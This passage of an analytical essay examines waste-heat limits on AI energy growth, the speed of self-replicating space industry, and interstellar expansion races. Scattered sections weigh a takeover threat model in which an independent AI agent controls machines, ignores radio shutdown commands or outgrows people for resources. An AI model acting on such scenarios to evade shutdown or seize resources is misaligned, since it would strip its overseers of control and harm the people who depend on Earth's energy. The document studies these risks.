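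Other researchers had reached similar results before them. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy assumed that energy use grows 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century, and accounted for greenhouse gases separately. He found that the surface would reach boiling point in just over 400 years. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, instead used the limit at which a runaway greenhouse begins and a planet can no longer cool itself. In climate models, this happens with 10% to 21% more sunlight than today, and waste heat would have the same effect after about 300 years of 2.3% growth. All these calculations use the same balance of incoming and outgoing heat, so their agreement supports the physics but is not evidence that growth will continue.

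Solar power eases the limit but does not remove it. Panels on the ground add heat only by absorbing light that Earth would otherwise reflect. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels would cause at most 30% as much warming as fusion or fossil fuel for the same energy. Real panels convert only about a fifth of the light, so they lose much of this advantage on bright desert but keep most of it over dark ocean. By the same formula, covering the whole planet with perfect panels would warm the surface by about 27 °C, because Earth would no longer reflect any sunlight. That would ruin the planet for people and leave no light for crops.

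Waste heat is a minor cause of warming today. Balbi and Lingam put it at about 0.04 watts per square metre averaged over Earth's surface, against 2.7 from greenhouse gases. In a 2026 preprint, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu warn that heat could pass a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years, and they propose AI's heat as a new planetary boundary. But they get this figure by dividing the heat needed for another 0.3 °C of warming by the heat Earth now gains each year. Greenhouse gases cause most of that gain, and the electricity used by data centres in 2025 was about one part in 12,500 of it.

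### Whether 15% is the right growth rate

The dates in the 15% column assume that all energy use grows as fast as data centres' use does. Data centres used about 1.5 EJ in 2024, and the other 99.8% of the world's energy went to heating, transport, factories and other uses, which grow far more slowly. At 15% a year, data centres would need about 40 years to use as much energy as the whole world uses now, which is the level the tables start from. Data centres alone would pass the 3 °C threshold about 78 years from now and match all of Earth's sunlight about 101 years from now.

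In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, AI demand grows at 15% a year and all other demand at 2%, but their headline figures don't separate the two. They expect AI to use as much electricity as the rest of the world combined by about 2050, which is right only if the rest stops growing. If it keeps growing at its recent 2.9% a year, AI would catch up closer to 2059.

Correcting the starting point therefore adds four decades to every date calculated at 15% growth. That delay matters a great deal to people alive today, but a change in the growth rate would matter more.

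### Whether growth would stay constant

Past forecasts give good reason to doubt that energy use would keep growing steadily. Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, recall that in 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner projected energy growth of 7% a year, as the data then suggested, and that growth has since slowed to around 2%. Starting from present demand, a civilisation would be using all of Earth's sunlight in 130 years at the earlier rate, but in about 450 years at the current one. They treat the Kardashev scale as a limit on what a civilisation could use, without assuming that it will reach that limit. Of ten imagined futures for Earth 1,000 years from now, only one passes the Type I level of energy use. Balbi and Lingam describe it as the future in which AI systems expand into space, with growth of 1% a year. Such scenarios show what is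 conceivable rather than how likely it is, but they do show that a civilisation can last without using much more energy.

Forecasters of data-centre demand don't expect 15% growth to last either. In the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, that rate applies only from 2024 to 2030. Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan’s electricity usage by 2030* (2025) quotes the agency's base case of about 1,200 TWh in 2035, which implies growth of about 5% a year after 2030. If demand kept growing at 5%, data centres would take 100 years after 2035 to use as much energy as the whole world does now. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps its outlook to 2030 close to the earlier one and points to bottlenecks in gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips. Investment could remove these bottlenecks, and the agency has since said demand after 2030 could be higher.

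Nachtrieb and Smith name four things that could slow AI's growth, although none of them changes the growth rates in their calculations. Developers may run out of good human-written text to train on by 2032. This would do little to limit energy use, because people can run finished models, including AI agents, without new text. A shift from training models to running them would save energy on each task, but total energy use also depends on how many tasks people and agents set. Rising electricity prices would limit energy use more, because they take effect automatically when supply falls behind demand. But high prices first reduce use by those least able to pay, who could be households rather than AI companies.

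Greater efficiency is the remaining way to slow the growth in energy use, but physics limits it. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. According to Zhu and Zhu, today's logic circuits use about 100,000 times as much. If the amount of computing grew by 15% a year, closing that gap would keep energy use flat for 77 years. Computing has grown much faster than that, since data centres' energy use rose by 15% a year even as each task came to need less energy. If computing doubled every year, closing the gap would keep energy use flat for only 17 years, after which energy use would have to double every year too. A computer that erased almost nothing could in principle get below the limit, but nobody has built a practical one on a large scale.

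Abbot and Malani ask whether an economy needs ever more energy. Between 1965 and 2020, world population grew by 1.54% a year, income per person by 1.73% and the output obtained from each unit of energy by 1.2%. Energy use therefore grew by 1.54 + 1.73 − 1.2, or about 2.07% a year. If population stopped growing and the other two rates held, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year, and the runaway greenhouse would be 1,500 to 2,000 years away. This slowdown may not occur in an economy run by AI, because AI systems can replace workers, and the number of AI systems could keep rising while the human population falls.

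In a fuller model, innovation becomes harder as ideas accumulate. Depending on how much harder, the waste-heat limit arrives in less than 100 years or never. The range is this wide partly because the model keeps economic growth fixed and makes energy fill any gap that innovation leaves, although energy accounts for only about 2% of output. A shortfall of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth therefore raises the growth of energy use by about five points. A real economy would probably grow more slowly instead. The model is better evidence that nobody can predict when the limit will arrive than it is for any particular date.

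Murphy also says that his extrapolation is not a prediction. He doubts that growth could continue for long on a fixed energy supply. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. If income kept growing tenfold each century while physical resources stayed fixed, people would eventually spend almost none of their income on food and energy. He thinks this is absurd, because one rich person could then buy the whole supply and raise the price. The argument shows that a rich society can still fight over things it needs, though it doesn't prove that growth must stop soon.

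### Who goes short

The growth formula treats demand as a single quantity, so it cannot predict who would lose out when demand meets a ceiling. Suppose AI demand grew at 15% a year and everything else at 2%. When the total reached the 3 °C threshold after 78 years, everything other than AI would use about 3,000 EJ a year, nearly five times today's total but less than 2% of all energy use. Taking this share as well would give the AI industry room for only about six more weeks of growth, so it would give up very little growth by leaving people their energy. People would still need some way to hold on to their share, because even a small gain can tempt an owner or agent who disregards people's losses.

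Heat is harder to divide than electricity because everyone on Earth lives in the same climate. Going from the 3 °C threshold to boiling point takes a nearly fortyfold rise in the heat released each year, or about 24 years at 15% growth. With better cooling, machines could keep working through much of that range while crops failed and people died. Human owners would share a strong interest in stopping early, but each would gain from running its own machines a little longer, and nobody now pays for releasing waste heat. AI agents indifferent to people would have less reason to stop, although hotter surroundings would make their hardware harder to cool.

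Balbi and Lingam see three possible outcomes for a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing: it can destroy itself, stop growing, or move its energy use off the planet. In the economic model in *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run*, growth can likewise continue only if something is done about the heat. Abbot and Malani point out that industry in space would not heat Earth's surface, so people could stay on Earth while machines grew elsewhere. Whether that happened in time would depend on how quickly machines could build industry in space with little help from Earth.

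## How fast machines can reproduce their own industry

Engineers have been designing self-replicating machines for use in space since at least 1980. Their estimates of how long a machine would take to copy itself range from weeks to centuries, and competition for resources between humans and AI systems would be very different at the two ends of that range.

### What the industry has to contain

Metzger, Muscatello and two colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center listed the equipment that a self-replicating industry on the Moon could start from in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016). The table totals their figures, including those for electronics.

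| Function | Equipment | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Power station and a machine that makes solar cells | 2,190 kg |
| Mining | Five small excavators | 445 kg |
| Refining | Two chemical plants and a metal refinery | 2,560 kg |
| Parts | Eight 3D printers | 2,030 kg |
| Assembly | Three humanoid robots | 450 kg |
| Control | Computers inside the machines, and operators on Earth | included above |

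The excavators carry lunar soil and ice to the plants. One chemical plant makes gases and water, the other makes plastics and rubbers from carbon in the polar ice, and the refinery makes crude alloys and ceramics. The printers shape these materials into parts, at a combined 4 kilograms an hour, and the robots assemble them. At first, people on Earth control the robots. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so the operator works in a simulation and the robot copies the movements. In the asteroid belt, the delay would be far too long for this, and the robots would have to operate without human control.

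At a sunny polar site the printers could run about 70% of the time. The 7.7-tonne set would then make its own weight in parts in just under four months. Building the next generation would take more than nine months, because poor lunar alloys would make it 2.5 times as heavy.

These times depend on printers faster than those on sale when Metzger and colleagues wrote. Their main case uses a speed of 0.5 kilograms an hour, but the printers on sale made 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds, each generation could take ten years to build the next. More printers would help only up to a point, because the industry has to copy the printers too. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70% of the time needs almost six months to produce its own weight. (The paper gives three months, which fits its smaller printer.) Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting the parts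 in metal, which they think could reach 1 kilogram an hour.

### Closure, and why chips come last

Closure is the share of its own parts, by mass, that an industry can make without imports. In the lunar set, the electronics weigh about 390 kilograms, or 5% of the total. A base that made everything else would therefore have 95% closure. That sounds close to independence, but the imports would soon limit its growth:

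largest yearly addition = yearly imports ÷ (1 − closure).

If rockets landed 1,000 tonnes of electronics a year, a base with 95% closure could add at most 20,000 tonnes of machinery a year, and one with 99% closure 100,000 tonnes. Any base short of full closure would have such a limit, and after reaching it would grow by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling, however fast its factories could work.

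Chips are the hardest part to make locally, but they weigh so little that they are the easiest to ship. Manufacturing them takes dust-free laboratories and lithography machines, which print circuits with light, and building this heavy equipment would use much of a young industry's output. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, the industry therefore imports whole machines first, then boxes of electronics, and later only the chips. The share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90% in the third generation to 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth. Cameras, motors and sensors for the robots also come from Earth in the early stages.

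Complete self-sufficiency can also slow an industry's reproduction. NASA's designers calculated in 1980 that a lunar factory could in principle extract all 84 elements that industry commonly uses. But the Moon's soil contains so little of some of them that making one copy of the factory would take 100 to 1,000 years. A factory designed to copy itself quickly therefore has to avoid using the rarest elements.

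Until an industry in space can make everything it needs to reproduce itself, it depends on deliveries from Earth, as orbital data centres do. This is true whether a company owns it or an AI agent has taken control of it. If deliveries ended, the industry would stop growing, but its existing machines would keep running until they wore out.

### Three designs

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the results of a 1980 NASA summer study at the University of Santa Clara. The study's lunar factory would have started from a 100-tonne "seed" that included 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots and 4 tonnes of assembly and repair robots. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the team chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could credibly send that load to the Moon, equal to about four Apollo lunar landers. The figure therefore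 isn't a calculated minimum. In the report's section on *Feasibility*, the team called building such a factory a "tremendously complicated and difficult task."

Metzger and colleagues start with much less. Their first machines cannot copy themselves and instead build cruder ones, roughly at the level of 1700s technology, which improve over several generations. In the fast version of the model, rockets land 41 tonnes in all and the industry grows to 40,000 tonnes, with as many as 100,000 humanoid robots. With generations two years apart, the industry doubles roughly once a year. In the slow version, the machines work at half speed, and 12 landed tonnes grow into only 156 tonnes and 60 robots. If limited sunlight lets the machines run only 40% of the time, the industry ends up less than a tenth as large.

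Getting the equipment to the Moon would be one of the easier steps. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that each tonne landed near the lunar pole requires about four tonnes in low Earth orbit. The fast version would need 164 tonnes in orbit, which a rocket that carries 200 could lift in one launch. Inventing the machines is harder, and the model leaves out both the cost of doing so and the operators' wages. The model is a spreadsheet, and its yearly doubling depends on the assumption that the robots and refineries will work. Metzger and colleagues describe their assessment as very rough.

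Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, imagined dismantling Mercury to build a Dyson swarm. They assumed that people will eventually be able to automate any task that can be performed, and asked what physics would then allow. Their project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The collectors deliver a third of the solar energy they receive, and a tenth of that energy is used to launch material into space. Half the planet's material is usable, and it takes five years to process material into new collectors and put them in place. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

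Once growth is steady, the swarm doubles every eight or nine months despite the five-year wait, because each collector lifts enough material during that wait to make hundreds of times its own area. A square kilometre of collector near Mercury receives about 9 gigawatts, of which 0.3 gigawatts goes into lifting material. At 9 megajoules per kilogram, this lifts 33 kilograms a second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that makes some 670 square kilometres of new collector.

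Heat would greatly slow the disassembly of Mercury. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by the pseudonymous blogger thequantummilkman, points out that the equipment on the planet would melt. If Mercury received the Sun's whole output, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate the energy away, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000 kelvin. The project would need less power than that, but still far more than solid equipment could survive.

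The alternative is to work more slowly. If half the energy lifts material and the other half becomes heat, removing the planet would take about 50 years at 4,000 kelvin, 850 years at 2,000 and nearly 14,000 years at 1,000, by the blogger's method. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the energy lifts material, so if all the rest became heat on Mercury, removal would take nine times as long.

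A builder could avoid most of the problem by making thinner mirrors and taking less of the planet. Removing 1% of Mercury's mass needs about 1.7% of the energy required to dismantle the whole planet, and would take 14 years at 2,000 kelvin on the more generous assumption. Asteroids are another option, since they are spread out and lose heat more easily. The 31-year figure is best treated as an illustration of how quickly doubling adds up. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a self-copying star probe that Freitas designed in 1980, which would have needed 500 years to make one copy, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly.

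### What robots can do in 2026

No robot in space has yet done any of this work on an industrial scale. Li and colleagues list 15 vehicles and other mobile machines that have operated on the Moon, Mars and an asteroid, including the car that Apollo astronauts drove. NASA's Opportunity rover drove the farthest, covering 45 kilometres in about 15 years. Another rover, Perseverance, drills small cores of Martian rock and seals them in tubes. The missions planned for 2026 to 2030 will do more prospecting, which is still far short of running a refinery for years without a mechanic. NASA's VIPER rover, for example, is meant to map water ice in craters that sunlight never reaches.

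People still build the robots used on Earth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. Most components are plentiful enough to allow faster growth. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast rotation into slow, exact movement. Current reducer supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, some 30 times current production, and making more will require new factories.

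The robots' skills are also limited. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) describes a field that still has to advance from "narrow automation" to machines that can cope with unfamiliar tasks. An industry without people would need such machines for jobs like repairing a broken refinery, which a robot that repeats one movement on a car line can't do.

### How fast industry could grow without human labour

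Some researchers expect much shorter doubling times once AI can do all the work that people do. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson estimated in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that robot factories using present technology could copy themselves about once a year. They expect three stages, in which AI systems first direct human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally machines build products almost atom by atom. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week. At that speed, an industry would grow more than a thousandfold in ten weeks. Nobody has built the atomic-scale factories that the last stage requires, so there is little evidence for testing such a figure.

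The yearly estimate has better support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, started from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables record the machines and buildings that each industry uses. In a simplified economy with one industry, the fastest possible growth rate is

g = (1 − a)/b,

where a is the share of output that production itself uses up, including replacements for worn-out machines, and b is the value of the machines and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output. If a were 0.5 and b were 0.7, output could grow at a continuous rate of 71% a year, which doubles it in just under a year. The full calculation does this for all 402 industries at once and treats robots and chips as goods that the economy produces. Binder finds that output could double about once a year,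 or in well under two years with construction delays.

Today's economies grow far more slowly because they consume about four-fifths of what they make and would lack workers for extra factories. If robots supplied the labour, owners could reinvest far more. Binder calculates that output would double every 20 months even if owners reinvested only half of it.

Growth would be slower in the first years because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools that make them are also scarce. In Binder's simulation, total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Investors would outbid others for machinery and construction workers, so factories might hire more people for a while. During those years, an AI agent with its own aims would depend heavily on human workers, who could also see what it was building.

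The tables describe factories on Earth, which have air, water, roads and rich ores. They are not direct evidence about the Moon, where machines would have to work without most of these. But growth on Earth would soon reach the heat limit. If all energy use doubled every year, its waste heat would pass the 3 °C threshold in just over eight years.

### The case for bottlenecks

Many economists doubt that growth could be anywhere near this fast. In a 2021 review of an earlier report by Davidson, the economist Benjamin Jones considered growth of 30% a year by 2100 very unlikely. At that rate, incomes would increase about 700-fold in 25 years. Companies would have to replace nearly all their equipment repeatedly, while the owners of the old equipment and the workers who ran it tried to block the change. The Texas order on data centres shows that political resistance to new industry can come quickly,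 although Binder replies that the investment would move to a more permissive state or country.

Jones's main argument is that growth is limited by bottlenecks, the things an economy needs but cannot produce much faster. Farming once made up about half of American output and now makes up a couple of per cent, because machines made food so cheap that most spending moved elsewhere. The cost of computing has improved by more than 30% a year, yet economic growth has not sped up. More self-driving cars won't shorten trips if the roads are full. Science has bottlenecks too, since even a brilliant AI system may have to wait for someone to build and run an experiment.

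Jones also wrote that machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive work. That judgement has held up poorly. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, but concedes that current systems are not close to doing everything people do. Still, the bottleneck argument doesn't depend on how good AI was in 2021.

Davidson replied that incomes could rise a hundredfold without new kinds of goods, if everyone in the world consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year. This answers Jones's point about invention better than his point about scarcity, because a hundred times as many people cannot all have a quiet house by the sea.

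Jones and Binder are partly measuring different things. Jones is interested in living standards, which depend on travel, health care and restaurant meals as well as on machines. An industry that makes only more machines can do without most of that, so slow progress in restaurants, for example, is no reason to expect slow growth in solar collectors. The quantity of machinery matters more than income per person in a contest over energy and materials.

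Bottlenecks could still occur inside the machine industry, which cannot grow faster than its slowest essential part. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because people would move to that task from the other nineteen. This argument works for labour because people can change jobs, but not for a gearbox or a lithography machine that nobody can yet make in large numbers. Such equipment would limit growth in the same way as imported chips would on the Moon. Better AI would probably help engineers design around many of these limits, but each redesign takes time to test.

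A yearly doubling of industry on Earth therefore seems possible some years after AI and robots can do nearly all industrial work, if governments allow it. The prediction that industry could double every few weeks is a guess about technology that does not exist. In space, even a yearly doubling depends on machines that nobody has tested there.

### What the doubling time changes

Suppose an industry in space already has a mass of a billion kilograms, or a million tonnes. It would have to grow by a factor of 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to equal Mercury's mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, which would take about 48 doublings.

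| Doubling time | From a billion kilograms to Mercury's mass | Growth during a four-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 years | about 280 trillion times |
| 8 months | 32 years | 64 times |
| 1 year | 48 years | 16 times |
| 3 years, as for robot production now | 145 years | 2.5 times |
| 5 years | 240 years | 1.7 times |

The starting size matters much less than the doubling time. Starting with a 100-tonne seed instead of a billion kilograms, a ten-thousandfold reduction, would add only 13 doublings. The table assumes a constant doubling time, which no real industry could maintain as it used up the best ores, ran into heat limits and, in later stages, moved material over ever longer distances.

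Differences in growth rate have the same effect on machines and people. If machines grow at a continuous rate r₁ and people at r₂, the number of machines per person changes as

R(t) = R(0) · exp((r₁ − r₂)t).

A yearly doubling means r₁ = 0.69. World population grew fastest in the 1960s, at about 2% a year. The Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America, grew by about 4% a year from 1880 to 1950, close to the fastest growth any human population has sustained for that long. If the human population grew at 4%, the number of machines per person would rise by a factor of exp(0.65 × 10), or roughly 700, in ten years. If there were initially one robot for every 100,000 people, robots would outnumber people in less than 18 years. Doubling the human growth rate to 8% would delay this by little more than a year. With human growth at 4% and robots doubling every three years, as production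 does now, it would take about 60 years.

People therefore cannot keep pace by growing in number. They could keep pace by owning machines that replicate just as quickly and stay under their control. The ratio between their machines and those of an independent AI agent would then stay the same.

### The cost of catching up

When two industries double at the same rate, the one that starts first stays ahead by a constant factor. Binder notes that with yearly doubling, a two-year head start means four times the output. A follower can catch up only by starting with more equipment or by growing faster.

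In an unpublished model of a Dyson swarm built from asteroids, described only on an online forum, the leader's area of solar collectors grows about 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five. A competitor who starts four years late would therefore have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up immediately. If the leader had spent $500 million, the competitor would need $40 billion, about the price of a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground, which a large company or a government could afford. After eight years at the same pace, the bill would be $3.2 trillion, and no launch industry could deliver the hardware in time even if someone found the money.

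Outsiders cannot check the model, and its figures should be used with caution. Growth of 80 times in four years means one doubling every seven or eight months, but the fifth year adds less than a doubling, and the author does not explain the slowdown. The description also claims that 0.1% of a full swarm would produce 700 million times more energy than Earth. That does not match the figures in the inventory, by which 0.1% of the Sun's output is about 19 billion times present human energy use, or about 2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The 80-fold estimate is still useful because the designs by Armstrong and Sandberg imply a similar pace, but neither the estimate nor the designs account for the heat that could slow a leader down.

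Catching up by growing faster costs less money but takes more time. Suppose the leader doubles every year and starts four years early, so it is 16 times as large when the follower begins. If the follower copies and improves the leader's designs and doubles every nine months, it would catch up after 12 years. The leader would grow by a factor of 4,096 in those 12 years, and the follower could catch up only if the leader left it enough energy, material and room to keep growing.

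## How distance and travel time shape the contest

The doubling times given so far assume that a new machine starts work as soon as it is built. In space it may first have to travel for months, and anyone who wants to inspect or stop it has to make the same trip. Trips between stars take years or centuries, which changes how fast an industry can grow and who can reach a resource first.

### Trips and signals inside the solar system

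A spacecraft travelling between two planets usually uses the least fuel by coasting along half an ellipse that touches both orbits. The table shows how long this takes if the orbits are treated as circles. The planets are in the right positions for such a trip only at intervals, so a shipper who misses one launch date has to wait for the next or burn far more fuel.

| From Earth to | Radio signal, one way | Cheapest trip | Time between launch dates |
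|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 3 to 5 days | short |
| Mercury | 5 to 12 minutes | 3.5 months | 4 months |
| Mars | 4 to 21 minutes | 8.5 months | 26 months |
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 15 to 31 minutes | 15.5 months | 15 months |

Mercury is harder to reach than the table suggests, because a spacecraft speeds up as it falls towards the Sun and then has to brake. NASA's MESSENGER probe saved fuel by flying past planets to slow down, and took more than six years to enter orbit around Mercury.

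Signal delays barely affect industrial growth. A signal to Ceres and the reply can take an hour, and an industry that doubles every year grows by less than a hundredth of one per cent in that time. Delays matter more for supervision. A person on Earth can't steer robots near Ceres, but can approve their plans or send a shutdown command.

If the robots ignored the shutdown command, people would have to send a ship. On the route that uses the least fuel, they might wait 26 months for a launch date and another 8.5 months for the ship to reach Mars. In that time, an industry there that doubled every year would grow sevenfold. A ship with more fuel could arrive sooner, but a shutdown system that works by radio would be far more useful.

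### How transport slows replication

Suppose each working machine makes b new machines a year, and each new machine travels for T years before it starts work. The machines that start work today left the factory T years ago, when there were fewer machines to make them. The number of machines, N, therefore grows as

dN/dt = b · N(t − T).

If growth is steady, N(t) = N(0) · exp(rt). Substituting this into the equation gives

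r = b · exp(−rT).

With b = 12 and no travel, r is 12 a year and the industry doubles every three weeks. With a one-year trip, r falls to about 1.86 a year and doubling takes about 4.5 months. The table compares this fast industry with one that would double once a year without travel.

| Trip before each machine starts work | Doubling time, fast industry | Doubling time, slow industry |
|---|---|---|
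| None | 21 days | 12 months |
| 3 days, as to the Moon | 23 days | 12 months |
| 8.5 months, as to Mars | 3.6 months | 17 months |
| 1 year | 4.5 months | 19 months |
| 15.5 months, as to Ceres | 5.3 months | 20 months |

Long trips slow fast replicators the most. With a one-year trip, making the fast industry's machines ten times as productive would cut its doubling time only from 4.5 months to 2.4. Travel also narrows the gap between competitors. If every machine had to make a one-year trip, a side whose machines replicate ten times as fast as its rival's would grow less than twice as fast.

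The equation leaves out losses on the way. It also leaves out any wait for a launch date, which would add to T.

Local material removes the delay, because a machine can mine an asteroid and use the products there. The first shipment from Earth still takes over a year, but that postpones the start of growth without slowing it afterwards. A rocky asteroid one kilometre across has a mass of about 1.4 billion tonnes. An initial 100 tonnes of machinery could double 23 times before using that up, if it could turn all the rock into more machinery. Imported chips need not cause delays either, because an operator can order them a year ahead.

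Travel delays also arise when material and energy are in different places. Sunlight at Ceres is only 13% as strong as at Earth, so a builder there has to accept weak power or send solar collectors on a long trip towards the Sun. Mercury has both material and strong sunlight nearby, which is another reason designers of Dyson swarms favour it.

### Why machines travel more cheaply than people

A person uses about 5 kilograms of food, water and oxygen a day without recycling. A return trip to Mars takes roughly 1,000 days, including the wait there for a launch date, so each traveller would need about 5 tonnes of supplies. That weighs as much as 33 of the humanoid robots in NASA's lunar plan. Recycling would save most of the water and oxygen, but the equipment adds weight and can break down. A robot uses no supplies while it is switched off and doesn't need to return to Earth.

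Machines can also withstand much greater acceleration than people. An electric launcher on the Moon has to bring its cargo to about 2.4 kilometres per second to escape the Moon's gravity. At three times Earth's gravity, which people can bear for a short time, the track would have to be 96 kilometres long. Electronics in guided artillery shells survive more than 10,000 times Earth's gravity, and at that acceleration the track would need to be only 29 metres long. Delicate equipment such as mirrors would need a longer track.

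A detector that flew to Mars with NASA's Curiosity rover measured a radiation dose of about 1.8 millisieverts a day. A year at that rate exceeds the 600 millisieverts that NASA allows an astronaut over a career. A chip would receive less than 20 rad in the same year, about a hundredth of the dose at which Google's chips first showed memory irregularities. Single cosmic-ray hits could still corrupt a calculation, but the computer can repeat it.

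Over longer distances, weight matters most. Sandberg's earlier work with Armstrong included a payload of only 30 grams. Accelerating it to half the speed of light takes as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station generates in five days. A 1,000-tonne ship with people on board would need as much energy as humanity now uses in about 22 years. Both also have to stop, and by the rocket formula in *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018), a ship that brakes from that speed with a fusion engine has to weigh about 100 times as much as its payload. Both would therefore need about 100 times as much energy. Nobody has built a fusion rocket, or a 30-gram machine that can start an industry.

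An owner of machines can accept losses that would be intolerable with people on board. If nine probes in ten fail, the owner can send 20 and expect two to arrive. People who want distant resources will therefore usually do better to send machines than to go themselves. The contest then depends more on who controls the machines than on who can make the trip, and machines get harder to control with distance.

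### The light-speed ceiling on growth

Light takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. A light year is the distance light travels in a year, and c is the speed of light, so a ship moving at 0.5c travels half a light year each year.

Nachtrieb and Smith extend their growth model to a civilisation that has used up the Sun's output and needs other stars. They assume that stars are spread evenly, so the power available within a sphere of radius X is proportional to X³. If demand grows at rate r, X³ has to grow at rate r too, and the edge of the sphere has to move outwards at

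dX/dt = rX/3.

The larger the sphere an industry occupies, the faster its edge has to move to sustain the same growth rate. Nothing travels faster than light, so growth has to slow by the time the sphere's radius reaches 3c/r, where c is the speed of light and r is the continuous annual growth rate. That limit is 20 light years at 15% growth and 100 light years at 3%. An industry that doubled every year would reach it at 4.3 light years, about the distance of the nearest star, so expanding to other stars could never sustain that pace.

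By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, energy use growing 15% a year from today would consume the Sun's entire output after 204 years. After another 33 years, even expansion at the speed of light could not sustain that rate. From then on, the maximum growth rate is 3c/X, where c is the speed of light and X is the radius of the settled region, so growth slows as the region expands. Doubling the number of stars in the region takes at least 26 years at a radius of 100 light years, and at least 260 years at 1,000 light years.

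Real growth would slow sooner. If ships travel at 0.5c, the ceiling applies at half the radius, and new arrivals need time to build collectors. Most of the galaxy's stars also lie in a disc roughly 1,000 light years thick, so an expanding sphere soon extends into regions with few stars.

Long travel times weaken the hope that AI systems would leave people alone because space is so large. An AI agent that wants to keep growing quickly could not get resources from distant stars in time to relieve a shortage at home, so it would still have a reason to use everything in the solar system. An agent that was content to grow slowly, or that only wanted a large total of resources in the end, would lose little by leaving Earth alone.

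### Leaving later and arriving first

An early start between stars can be worthless if a rival later builds faster ships. Suppose one fleet leaves at 0.5c and another leaves ten years later at 0.9c. They draw level at the distance L where

L/0.5 = 10 + L/0.9,

which gives L = 11.25 light years. The slow fleet takes 22.5 years to get there. The fast one waits ten years and travels for 12.5. The early fleet would be first to the dozen or so nearest star systems and second everywhere else.

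Sandberg states the general rule. Waiting d years for a faster ship pays if

L · (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d,

where v₁ is the speed available now and v₂ the speed available later. The farther the target, the smaller the improvement that justifies waiting. For a target a billion light years away, it is worth waiting a year to gain a billionth of the speed of light.

Everyone might therefore wait until there is little left to improve. Sandberg points out that waiting would favour whoever is richest by then, which gives a weaker group a motive to launch early and in secret. The rule also applies inside the solar system, but distances there are so short that a craft that leaves a few months late can seldom make up the time in flight.

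### Why the richer group arrives first

*Space races* also asks what happens when two groups start from the same place at the same time and want the same stars. Sandberg assumes that both have reached the limits of technology and can convert matter completely into energy. Each divides its resources between probes and the energy that drives them. If a group has total mass R and launches probes with a combined mass M, it has (R − M)c² of energy for acceleration, and the probes need (γ − 1)Mc². Setting these equal gives

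γ = R/M.

γ measures how much energy a moving probe has compared with one at rest. It is 1 at rest, 2 at 0.87c and 4 at 0.97c. A group with twice the resources can thus send the same probes with twice the γ. If the poorer group reaches γ = 2, it arrives at a star 100 light years away after 115 years. The richer one gets there after 103 and claims the star.

The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a few good targets, but a richer rival that sees this can do the same. The poorer group's best chance is therefore surprise. Sandberg's result that the richer group pre-empts the other holds only if each can see what the other is doing.

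Limits on probe speed also help the weaker side. At 87% of the speed of light, the thin gas between the stars delivers about 46 kilowatts per square metre to the front of a probe, about 34 times the intensity of sunlight near Earth. A collision with a dust grain is like an explosion. Thick shields may protect a probe at moderate speeds, but at some point extra energy no longer makes it arrive sooner. The richer group can then only send more probes, which Sandberg compares to buying more lottery tickets.

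A group can also overtake a richer rival by collecting resources on the way. In Sandberg's example, one group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to send probes directly to a target 200 light years away. They travel at 83% of the speed of light and arrive in 240 years. The other group can reach only 55% of the speed of light and would need about 360 years if it flew directly. If it first settles nearby stars and pools their resources, it can arrive in 214 years. To arrive first, it must spend between seven and 40 years gathering resources.

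This example is fragile. The model treats resources as spread smoothly through space, but a ship at 0.55c needs almost eight years to reach even the nearest star. Sandberg also cites an earlier estimate that a newly settled system takes about 40 years to become useful, which would take up the whole period in which gathering is worthwhile. He notes that the richer group could have gathered resources too.

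The broader result depends on two larger assumptions. The first is that groups can turn large amounts of matter completely into energy. Nobody knows how to do this, so real groups would probably launch with sunlight or fusion and reach lower speeds. The second is that any claimed resource is secure, which Sandberg assumes because its holder could destroy it rather than hand it over. That is plausible between distant stars, but inside one solar system, a group that controlled most of the Sun's power might prevent its rival from launching. If an AI agent and people raced for the stars, the outcome would largely depend on who held more of the solar system at the start.

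### What a long race selects for

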